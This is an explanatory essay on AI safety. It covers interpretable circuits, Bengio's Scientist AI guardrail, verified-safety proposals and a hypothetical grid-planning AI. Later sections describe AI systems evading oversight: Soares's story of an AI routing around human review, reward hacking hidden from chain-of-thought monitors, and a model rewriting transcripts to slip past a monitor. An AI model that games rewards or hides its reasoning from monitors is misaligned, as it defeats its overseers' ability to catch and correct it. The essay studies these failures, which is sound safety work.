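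The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed standard. The part that remained was the circuit for that task. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

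The complete circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared and another identifies which kind it is. Later, an attention mechanism uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model writes the matching mark. Gao and colleagues checked this by freezing every other node at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they instead removed only the circuit's nodes, its performance dropped severely.

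Another circuit counts brackets to decide how many are needed to close a list. It takes an average over all the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model failed this way when they tested it, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The operators would like to use an understanding of the grid AI's workings in the same way, to find a failure that no test has yet revealed.

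*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended this work to single weights. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

The largest recent model of this kind is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. It has a new architecture intended to make it interpretable, according to Powered by AI's *Guide Labs debuts a new kind of interpretable LLM* (2026). Dataconomy describes the model as a research prototype and reports that the company plans a larger version, with the ability to act as an agent still to come.

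### A predictor with no goals

These designs make an AI's bad aim easier to find but don't prevent it from having one. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to separate knowledge from goals altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without trying to bring anything about. It would consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. If people still wanted an agent to plan the grid rewrite, the Scientist AI could estimate the harm from each action and block the dangerous ones.

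The fullest account of the design comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its core is a neural network called the Predictor. Given some context *x*, it estimates the probability that a statement *y* is true, based on a prior and a fixed dataset *D*:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid x, D)$$

Before training, a separate process labels the data. If a manual states that every substation has the standard relays, the process records only that the manual made this claim on a certain date. It uses the plain form, "every substation has the standard relays", only for measurements, proofs and hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate. An AI trained on the labelled data would have reason to estimate how often such manuals are out of date, and so might avoid the honest error about the old substations.

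The labels also address the problem of the two reporters in the SmartVault. They make "people would say that the diamond is safe" and "the diamond is safe" different statements, so the operators can ask about the second. But the labels alone can't guarantee that the network gives the second statement its intended meaning. Bengio and colleagues accept that this meaning has to come from the wider pattern of evidence.

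The readable part is called the Explainer. For a difficult question, it proposes statements that bear on the answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are and what would follow from them. Suppose the question is whether step 2,317 will lead to a serious blackout, and the Explainer proposes "the new connection accepts commands from outside the control network". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 60%. It puts the chance of a blackout at 30% if the statement is true and 1% if it is false. The overall chance is

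$$0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.184$$

or 18.4%. The operators see the statement as well as the number, and can send someone to check whether the connection really accepts outside commands. They can't see why the Predictor said 60%, because that estimate comes from an ordinary neural network. The written explanation is part of the calculation, but it rests on judgements that are no more readable than those of any other model.

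The guardrail compares this risk, *p*, with the risk of doing nothing, *p*₀, and blocks the action if

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where α is a threshold that people set. If the risk of a blackout without step 2,317 is 1%, the step multiplies the odds of one by about 22. The left-hand side is then 3.1, and any threshold below that would stop the step.

An AI that only predicts might still manipulate people through its predictions. To address this, the designers propose a training rule they call consequence invariance. Training rewards the Predictor for explaining the fixed dataset, never for what happens after somebody acts on its answers. The Predictor would therefore get none of the feedback that can teach a chatbot to flatter users when it learns from their approval.

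Bengio and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To let a serious plot through, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many separate questions in a coordinated way. If a plot needed 20 false reassurances, and each had an independent 10% chance of happening by accident, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. The actual proof is more rigorous, but it also depends on dangerous patterns being rare and on training having no tendency to produce them. A shared gap in the data could cause many related mistakes at once. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it measures danger against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same data. If the data contain no sign that the old substations are different, the ideal reasoner would miss this too.

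The theory was well ahead of the engineering in late 2026. The 2026 paper specifies what the labelling process must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, only proposes experiments to test the assumptions. LawZero had about 40 staff in July, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026), and its immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. That month LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September LawZero secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to Riehl's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). According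 to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Checking a plan against a model of the world

A guardrail that estimates risk can be wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines what must not happen. The verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

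The grid operators' world model would include power lines, breakers, demand and weather. Their specification might require that dispatchers can always override the automatic controls within two seconds, and that no region loses power for more than an hour. The model has to cover every effect of the plan that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Any simplifications should err on the side of caution.

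The proposal also allows for uncertainty about the world model. Suppose the operators are 95% confident in a model where every substation has the standard equipment, and give 5% to one where some lack it. The verifier proves that the chance of a long blackout is at most 0.1% in the first model and 40% in the second. The overall limit is

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.021$$

or 2.1%, about 21 times higher than if they had considered only the first model. A stricter rule would require the plan to be safe in every model on the list, and would reject it. Either way, the old substations count only because somebody put them on the list.

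People have to read the world model and the specification, but the AI that wrote the plan can remain completely opaque. This makes the method closer to output evaluation than to process inspection, although it requires the relevant knowledge and goals to be written down where people can examine them. The method would catch the unsanctioned subgoal at once if the specification protected the dispatchers' override, whether or not the AI meant any harm.

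The largest attempt to build such a system is *Safeguarded AI*, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, first sketched the idea in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, and he still considers the programme an open agency architecture. It originally included £18 million for a non-profit to develop the machine learning, and a "gatekeeper AI" to be tested in areas such as energy networks.

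ARIA later turned away from the machine-learning plan and shifted its applications' focus to cybersecurity, citing the rapid advance of frontier AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* proposes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified products. This would serve the parts of the grid software that people can specify mathematically, but the gatekeeper for energy networks would have been closer to what the operators need.

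### Can people understand the whole from its parts?

Suppose the developers succeed, and each of the 4,000 steps comes with an accurate explanation. Step 120 gives repair crews a shared login. Step 1,450 lets maintenance logins adjust the settings that protect equipment from overload. Step 2,317 opens the remote connection. An engineer could approve each step after reading its explanation, but together the three steps let anyone who learns the shared password change the protection settings from anywhere.

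Supporters of factored cognition would reply that the plan can be arranged as a tree, so that nobody has to compare every step with every other. Ten steps form a group, ten groups a section and ten sections a chapter, which makes 400 groups, 40 sections, 4 chapters and one complete plan. For each of these 445 units, a reader checks that its parts, of which there are at most ten, would together achieve the unit's described result if each part worked as described. At an hour per check, the work would take one engineer about eleven weeks, rather than the more than sixty years needed to compare every pair.

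The tree works only if every description mentions everything that could matter elsewhere. The three steps above belong to different chapters, so a reader first sees them together at the top, where the descriptions might read "better access for repair crews", "modern equipment protection" and "easier maintenance". The shared password was left out at a much lower level. If every description had to list the permissions that its steps grant, a program could search for dangerous combinations. That would catch this case, but only if somebody already knew that permissions were worth listing.

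Readable networks have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Each circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand took about a day of a researcher's time, and they chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. If the grid AI used 100,000 such circuits, one person would need about 400 working years to read them. Even the bracket-counting circuit, in a tiny model, has hundreds of connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. They hope that AI systems can do most of the reading, but acknowledge that more capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply.

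Readable parts are still useful despite this objection. If the grid fails in a trial, a record of every substep lets engineers find the cause and fix it, whereas an opaque planner might only produce another plan. But the objection does mean that approving a plan also requires checking it as a whole, through critics like Drexler's or a verifier.

### The cost of being readable

The operators turned to an AI because they couldn't do the task themselves, and a readable AI may not be able to do it either. The clearest measurement comes from the sparse networks, which Gao and colleagues estimate need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. If training a dense model costs $10 million, training an equally capable sparse one would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The researchers also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens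 of millions of nonzero weights. Better software could reduce the computing power needed, but they think sparse networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they don't expect to train a readable frontier model this way.

They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones. A series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, might reveal patterns that also occur in much larger systems. They also trained "bridges" that translate between the activations of a sparse model and a dense one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A sparse model might therefore help explain one narrow but important behavior of a frontier model, such as deception, at a cost developers could afford. If that worked, it would be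 another tool for interpreting opaque models after they have been trained.

There is no comparable figure for what the other designs give up, but their supporters acknowledge that they give something up. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on its final results can almost always improve it by any single measure, and that doing so gradually destroys the meaning of its components. Early vision and language systems had separate, understandable parts, but systems trained as a whole replaced them. Externalised reasoning has a further drawback, because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. This matters less in mathematics and in programming, which makes up much of the grid rewrite, because the work in both already has to be written down.

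Stuhlmüller and Byun think readable systems have an advantage on long projects. Outcome supervision needs many examples of success and failure, and developers can't collect thousands of them for a project like rebuilding a national grid. They can get far more feedback on short steps.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, raised a more basic objection to dividing an AI into services. He argued that either the pieces are too limited to do the important work, or one of them is intelligent enough to bring back the problem of controlling a powerful AI. Drexler replied that he had never assumed the pieces would be limited, and that very capable systems would find it hard to conspire if people arranged their roles well. This answers the objection that the pieces would be too limited, but it makes the operators' safety depend on the arrangement, because the individual systems may still be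 opaque.

LawZero goes further and denies that its design involves a trade-off, on the grounds that the same honesty makes the Predictor both accurate and safe. Bengio and colleagues expected a Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power. Nobody has yet trained one at a scale that would test this against the leading agents. The comparison matters because the Predictor can protect the grid only if it foresees the consequences of a plan at least as well as the agent that wrote it. *AI Safety* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the Predictor assesses a proposed software patch, and treats the Predictor as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

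Stuhlmüller and Byun thought that if early advanced AI caused trouble, people would probably switch to process supervision for the most important uses, as long as somebody had already learned to make it work. They didn't expect readable systems to prevail everywhere.

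## Can a plan be dangerous when no thought behind it looks wrong?

Suppose the operators can read all of the grid AI's reasoning and find no aim in it that they object to. To approve the rewrite, they still have to assume that a skilled planner with no bad aims produces acceptable plans.

Inspecting an AI's thoughts can miss a dangerous plan in at least four ways. The AI might make an honest mistake, or sincerely pursue values that differ slightly from its operators'. It might represent a harmful subgoal in concepts that its inspectors don't recognise. Or the harm might come from a combination of many steps or many agents, none of which is harmful alone.

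### Honest mistakes and slightly wrong values

A plan of 4,000 steps can easily contain a serious mistake even if the planner is very good. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being free of serious mistakes, and mistakes are independent, the whole plan has a $0.999^{4000}$, or about 2%, chance of being free of them. At 99.99% per step, the chance is 67%.

The AI's reasoning might contain thousands of assumptions about equipment, weather and demand, nearly all of them true. A monitor could list them, but it would need an outside reason to pick out the one about the old substations.

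Slightly wrong values can be just as hard to notice. Suppose the operators ask for reliability, and the AI takes this to mean as few home-hours without power as possible. On a very cold evening there isn't enough electricity, and the AI has to disconnect some homes. It could disconnect a city of 400,000 homes for six minutes, which is 40,000 home-hours, or a mountain valley of 2,000 homes for ten hours, which is 20,000. It chooses the valley, and does so again on the next cold evening. The operators would have chosen the city, because ten hours without heating can kill people.

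An engineer using the same slightly wrong measure would probably do less damage, because people compare only a few options and reject those that seem outrageous. An AI that compares millions of options is more likely to find ones that score well on the measure but that its operators would not want.

In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), the alignment researcher Rohin Shah thinks there is a non-trivial chance that powerful AI will have goals good enough to avoid an existential catastrophe, even without much work on alignment. But an AI could easily meet that standard and still leave the valley in the dark.

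### Harm that nobody planned

Suppose the rewrite puts a separate AI agent in charge of each of twelve regions. Each agent calculates that its region will be 300 megawatts short on a very cold evening, sees that neighbouring countries have 1,000 megawatts to spare, and plans to import what it needs. Together they plan to import 3,600 megawatts, which leads to a blackout. Someone who read the thoughts of all twelve agents would find a sensible plan in each, and would notice the fault only by adding up the imports.

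In September 2021, Yudkowsky discussed the dangers of advanced AI with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic than he was about controlling it, and described a similar difficulty within a single brain. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, small adjustments may happen throughout its brain. The adjusted parts later work together to catch mice, although it is hard to point to any one part that is searching for a way to catch them. Yudkowsky warned that somebody could inspect every neuron for goal-directed behaviour and miss it.

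*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* describes a case with no thoughts to inspect. In 2000, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Eventually the organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment and start again when the program released them. They passed the test as if they had meant to deceive Ofria, but they behaved this way because the program had deleted those that failed.

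### Soares's "Deep Deceptiveness"

Nate Soares argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that an AI might deceive its developers even if they train it never to think about deceiving anyone. He wrote the essay after talking to researchers at large AI companies who thought simply training AI not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working.

In his story, an AI is designing a bacterium with a diamond-like shell and sends instructions for experiments to a lab run by people. Training has left it with a mechanism that shuts down any thought resembling deception, including thoughts about how the operators review its work.

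1. The AI prepares an unusually long set of instructions and checks what could go wrong. It notices that longer instructions have led to longer delays, and estimates a more than 1% chance that this set will block the laboratory for 200 years.
2. The real reason for the delays is that the operators are reading the instructions, and they often reject very long ones. But the AI can't think about their review, and its developers have kept it from remembering the rejections. It therefore sees a serious technical fault.
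3. It looks for a pattern. The delays depend on how long and how unfamiliar the instructions are, and also on what kind of questions the operators have been asking that day. At this point its thoughts begin to stall, because they are getting too close to the forbidden subject.
4. Another part of the AI notices the stalling and tries a technique that has worked on other problems, which is to translate the problem into an abstract network of points and connections. Some of the points stand for operators, and the strength of their connections represents how carefully they check the AI's work.
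5. The AI searches this network and finds a solution. It should send about a dozen much smaller requests first, and then send the long one on a particular weekday. Nothing stops this thought, because the mechanism never learned to recognise deception in an abstract network.

The AI has found a way around the operators' review without ever thinking about avoiding it. The developers can't easily extend the mechanism to cover abstract networks, because the AI uses the same kind of network to play strategy games and route data, and it might get worse at both.

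In the story, the AI then translates its solution back into ordinary terms and finds that it makes perfect sense. It starts investigating why it couldn't think of the solution directly, and the safeguard looks to it like a fault that needs repair.

Soares concludes that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. It is a fact about the world that misleading the operators would help the AI achieve its immediate goal, and a general problem-solver is good at finding and using such facts. Developers can train the AI to avoid particular thoughts, but they can't train it to stop combining useful ways of thinking without crippling it. In a more extreme example, an AI decides that a task is too hard for it and builds a second AI to do it. The first AI doesn't copy over the mechanism that blocks deception, and this omission isn't a deceptive thought either.

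The grid AI might learn that anything involving the control room takes months to approve, while maintenance equipment takes a day. If it then looked for the design that would be approved fastest, it could choose a remote connection labelled as a maintenance port without considering what the label would make the operators believe.

Soares sees two solutions. Developers could build an AI for which deceiving the operators really wouldn't serve any of its goals, or they could understand its mind well enough to notice when harmless ways of thinking begin to combine into deception. For the second, he would probably want the AI to alert its operators whenever a clever new combination sharply raised its expected chance of success, so that a large group of experts could review that combination. The second solution is still process inspection, but it is much more demanding than searching for thoughts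 that look deceptive.

Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real AI thinking to be stranger. Commenting on a draft, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center objected that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly hope to train it to report its thinking faithfully, not just to penalise deception. Soares replied that an AI may understand its own thinking perfectly well and not care to report it. Xu also asked why the AI would resort to an abstract network when something far more mundane might work, which Soares thought was a fair question.

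The AI in the story still models the people who check its work, as points in the network. An inspector who looked for anything that represents the overseers, and not just for thoughts that resemble deception, could find those points. The story is therefore a much stronger objection to a narrow deception detector than to inspection in general, and Soares says he doesn't mean it as a criticism of attempts to elicit latent knowledge.

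### Is the danger in the planner or in the plan?

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky told Ngo that people mistake the source of an AI's danger, which is "the work you're trying to do", whatever method the AI uses to do it. He suggested imagining an AI that wants paperclips as a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind to inspect, but it would be extremely dangerous because some of the outputs that lead to more paperclips also kill people.

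He compared the problem to building an AI that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. The two skills are nearly the same, so nobody would get such an AI by default. Similarly, an AI that can plan around storms, broken lines and ageing equipment has most of what it needs to plan around dispatchers.

Ngo objected that an AI can work out how to reach a goal without having that goal. If it only answered questions about imaginary situations, such as what plan would make an imaginary grid more reliable, it would have no reason to choose its words to influence anybody. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system might be noticeably less dangerous if anyone could build it, though training might not produce it. But if the operators described their real grid and called it imaginary, they would get the same plan that a more obviously dangerous AI might have produced.

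Ngo also asked whether training could produce an AI that spends 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing microscopic machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, and that to be safe it would have to spend so little that it never completed the thought.

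Their other disagreement was about how capable an AI has to be before any of this applies. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo pointed out that the AI systems that mastered chess, Go and protein folding could do little else. He expected this pattern to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research. If so, AI could do a lot of useful work, including research on its own safety, before it became dangerously general. Yudkowsky said he was fine with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but not with one designing microscopic machines that could transform the world. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 are consistent with both views.

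Yudkowsky later complained to Shah that optimistic proposals stay too abstract. People imagine an AI designing revolutionary technology when asked how useful it will be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it will be. A concrete example, such as megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, makes it obvious that the AI is powerful and that no human could check what it is doing.

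He is right that a plan's effects don't depend on its author's motives. If a saboteur and a loyal engineer submitted the same 4,000 steps, the grid would behave the same way. But motives affect which steps the operators are likely to receive. A saboteur picks a harmful plan from among those that would look good to the operators, while a loyal planner has no reason to. Evidence about motives is therefore evidence about the plan, although it can't rule out the kind of harm the valley suffered.

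### How much honesty would help

An AI that wanted lasting control of the grid would have to get its plan past simulations, auditors and engineers, and then keep control after people noticed. To do that, it would probably have to think about what those people would see and how they would react. Shah makes a related point about AI systems that only write plans. Such a plan could cause extinction only if it were complicated enough that the people carrying it out didn't realise where it led. So requiring people to carry out the plan raises the level of intelligence an AI would need to cause extinction, even if it doesn't solve the problem.

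This also weakens Yudkowsky's reply about the 1%. If the grid AI wrote 2 million tokens of reasoning, 1% would be 20,000 tokens, or dozens of pages, about how to manage its operators. That much thinking could be lethal, but a good monitor would have a fair chance of finding it if it was in a form that somebody could read.

If inspection could show that nobody was trying to get a fault through, the operators could also rely much more on ordinary safeguards such as simulations, staged introductions and independent reviews. Suppose they have five independent checks, each of which catches half of all serious faults. An accidental fault has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five, and a sixth check would halve that chance. But a saboteur who knows the checks can look for a fault that passes every one of them, and a sixth check would only add one more condition for that fault to meet.

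But the AI in Soares's story adapted to a safeguard without intending to, because it treated the delays from human review as a problem to solve. If the grid AI's training rewards it for getting plans approved quickly, its honest mistakes may also end up in the places reviewers are least likely to check. The argument for ordinary safeguards is stronger if the AI gains nothing from approval.

Honesty would also let the operators learn about risks by asking the AI. They might ask who would be worst off under the new software and learn that 2,000 homes in one valley would lose power for ten hours on most cold evenings. They could also ask which assumptions the AI had not checked, and it might list the standard relays.

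Asking the twelve regional agents would help less, because each could honestly answer that its own plan was sound. The operators would have to ask an AI that knew all twelve plans.

### Can people learn concepts from a superhuman AI?

An honest answer is useful only if the operators can understand it. Suppose the AI has found a pattern in the grid's voltage that engineers have never named, and it designs several steps of its plan to keep that pattern low. The pattern rises whenever dispatchers intervene by hand, and the easiest way to keep it low is to stop them from intervening. An inspector might find the subgoal of reducing pattern 7,041 in the AI's activations, describe it correctly, and see nothing wrong with it.

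Chess is useful for studying this problem because machines play it much better than people do. AlphaZero, an AI from DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. A superhuman AI may therefore share many of our concepts without being taught them.

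*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) reports a less encouraging result from a different, grandmaster-level network. The researchers detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The deeper layers might use unfamiliar concepts, or represent familiar ones in a form that the researchers' tools missed.

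If an AI has concepts that people lack, people might still be able to learn them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones it had explored. They looked for candidate concepts in the form of simple patterns that were consistently stronger or consistently weaker along the preferred continuation. A weaker pattern could represent something that its play avoids.

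They then filtered the candidates. A concept passed the first stage if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero didn't know it but could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, many of which were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position. The second stage tested for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games accounted for a concept better than patterns from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

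In one position that illustrates a surviving concept, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero moves the queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

The grandmasters first tried to solve a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Overall, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. All four improved, but one went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, and another only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15.

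Performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. With only four participants, differences in puzzle difficulty could affect the results a lot. The grandmasters might also have simply learned to look for stranger moves, although players at that level already do so routinely. The researchers had compared the weaker AlphaZero's progress with its progress when it learned from random positions, but they didn't make that comparison for the grandmasters.

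For the grid operators, the more serious limitation is that the grandmasters learned to use the concepts without necessarily being able to explain them. The method produces no written description, and the researchers say their own attempts to describe the concepts may not capture their full depth. The method also finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, but it doesn't need people to label examples of a concept in advance. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* notes AI researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should continue to work on superhuman systems.

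Chess is also easier than the grid because we know AlphaZero is trying to win, so a grandmaster never has to ask whether its concepts serve some other purpose. An engineer who had learned to recognise pattern 7,041 would still need to find out what happened to the dispatchers when the pattern stayed low.

### What the operators still have to check

Inspection can probably help more with slightly wrong values than with the other three failures, because the AI has no reason to hide them and the measure it is using may appear in its reasoning. The operators then have to work out what that measure would lead the software to do. If they asked which homes it would disconnect on the coldest evening of the year, for example, they would be unlikely to miss the valley.

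It can also reduce the danger from unfamiliar concepts, but how much depends on how many of them people can learn. Until people learn them, the operators can test the plan for the effects they fear most, whatever the AI calls those effects. They can reject the plan without understanding pattern 7,041 if a dispatcher's command to open a breaker has no effect in a simulated emergency.

Inspection is much less useful for catching honest mistakes, which takes surveys of the equipment, trials and reviewers who know things the AI doesn't. For example, reading the thoughts of twelve regional agents one at a time won't reveal that their imports add up to 3,600 megawatts. The operators have to run all twelve together on a simulated cold evening to find that out.

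## Why can training make an AI's reasoning less readable?

Suppose the grid AI's developers train it on thousands of smaller jobs, and a monitor reads its reasoning on each one. When the monitor flags a passage, the developers would naturally lower the AI's score for that job, so that training makes the bad behaviour less common. But the AI can avoid the penalty either by not misbehaving or by misbehaving without writing anything the monitor would flag. Training reinforces whichever gets the higher score, even if the AI has no wish to hide anything.

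Imagine that the AI can do each job in three ways. Honest work earns 0.4 on average, because the jobs are hard, and the monitor never flags it. Open cheating earns 1.0, but the monitor flags it 90% of the time. Unrevealing cheating also earns 1.0, and its reasoning gives away so little that the monitor flags it only 10% of the time. If each flag costs 1, the averages are:

| | Reward for the job | Chance of a flag | Average after the penalty |
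|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0% | 0.4 |
| Open cheating | 1.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Unrevealing cheating | 1.0 | 10% | 0.9 |

Without the penalty, training would favour both kinds of cheating equally over honest work. The penalty makes open cheating the worst choice and unrevealing cheating the best. Honest work wins only if the AI doesn't find a way to cheat unrevealingly. That might happen if the cheating is too complicated to work out without writing it down, or if the AI never happens to try it, since training can reinforce only what the AI does. But training runs are long, and an AI that stumbles on unrevealing cheating once in 10,000 attempts will do so about 100 times in a million.

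A heavier penalty doesn't reliably fix this. With a penalty of *P*, unrevealing cheating earns 1 − 0.1*P*, so honest work earns more once *P* exceeds 6. But if the AI finds a way to cheat that the monitor flags only 1% of the time, *P* has to exceed 60. Real monitors also flag some honest work. With a penalty of 60 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the average penalty on honest work would be 0.6, which is more than honest work earns.

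Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He wrote this in 2022, before companies had released reasoning models. Researchers now use "optimization pressure" to mean any training signal that rewards a model for changing how its reasoning looks. They call the result "obfuscation" if the reasoning stops revealing a behaviour while the behaviour continues.

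### When the monitor's verdict counts

The best-known test of this is an OpenAI experiment that Bowen Baker and colleagues published in March 2025. They used a monitor that caught most of an agent's cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the agent's reward, the agent learned to keep cheating while revealing less about it in its reasoning. This result is a major reason researchers consider CoT monitoring fragile.

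A smaller experiment modelled on OpenAI's shows how this can develop. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained an open 7-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs. The model saw two tests for each program, and the researchers kept a third hidden. A program written only to pass the two visible tests earned the full reward, but the hidden test could expose it. The model also earned more if a monitor reading its reasoning saw no cheating.

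For about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, the model cheated less. Then it learned to write reasoning that fooled the monitor, and the cheating returned. The toy case predicts this order, because honest work earns more reward than open cheating until the model learns to hide its cheating. The researchers had first trained the model on a few examples of cheating to make cheating easier to find. The experiment therefore shows what a penalty does to a model that already cheats, but not how often models start cheating.

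In two other tasks, the reasoning became misleading even without a penalty. In one, the model worked on hard mathematics problems with a grading flaw that the researchers hinted at. In the other, it translated theorems into Lean and earned the reward for anything that compiled, including statements with no real content. In both tasks, the model wrote what looked like genuine reasoning and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. The monitor's accuracy dropped sharply, although its verdict did not affect the reward. This was probably because the reward depended only on the answer, so training did not require the reasoning to match the answer. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward made the problem worse.

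The text itself remained clear, so "less readable" can be a misleading description of this. Anwar and colleagues had another AI rate the finished models' reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, the two ratings described earlier. Legibility was above 3.9 in every case. When the monitor's verdict was part of the reward, coverage rose from 2.1 to 3.3 on the mathematics problems and from 0.8 to 1.7 on the programming tasks. The reasoning looked more complete, but the monitor was wrong more often. So if the grid AI's training had rewarded it for satisfying a monitor, thorough and well-organised reasoning would give the operators little reassurance.

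Repeated feedback can help a model evade a monitor even without training. In an April 2026 report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes asking the model to rewrite transcripts of cheating so that the company's training monitor would be less likely to detect it. None of the transcripts fell below the threshold for a severe alert when the model had one attempt at each, but about 40% did when it had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between them. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard for the monitor, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. A company that did train against its monitor would give the model less detailed feedback, but over far more than 50 attempts.

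### Pressure that nobody intends

Developers can avoid putting direct pressure on an AI's reasoning by hiding it from everything that helps set the reward. Korbak and colleagues warn that indirect pressure can still affect the reasoning, sometimes through decisions unrelated to monitoring.

One such decision is to make reasoning shorter, which saves money. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, reports a test of this on GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model. The researchers rewarded the model for correct answers to difficult science questions and, when all its attempts at a question were correct, penalised long responses. After 200 training steps, a score combining legibility and coverage had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

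That is a modest drop, but a length penalty removes text that doesn't help the AI earn reward, and a monitor may need some of that text. If the grid AI trains on a simulation in which every substation has the standard relays, writing "assume all substations have the standard relays" doesn't improve its score. That sentence might be one of the first to go, and the engineers would then lose their best chance of noticing the mistake.

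Training with a preference model, which scores answers by predicting what people would like, can also make an AI's reasoning less readable. The same weights produce the answer and the reasoning, so training the AI to give agreeable answers can make its reasoning more agreeable too, even if the preference model sees only the final answer. According to Anwar and colleagues, other researchers have found that obfuscation learned from supervision of outputs can carry over to tasks outside the training. If human raters see the reasoning, their reactions to it can also influence the training. Companies that show the reasoning to their customers may come under pressure to make it look safe.

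Fixing flawed training tasks is almost unavoidable, but it can have a similar effect over several training runs. Suppose 100 tasks have a flaw that the AI can exploit. It writes openly about 80 of the flaws, so the developers find and fix those. The next model still trains on the other 20, which the developers missed because the AI's reasoning didn't mention them. It cheats on fewer tasks, but the only cheating that still earns a reward is the kind that doesn't show in the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues compare this to evolution.

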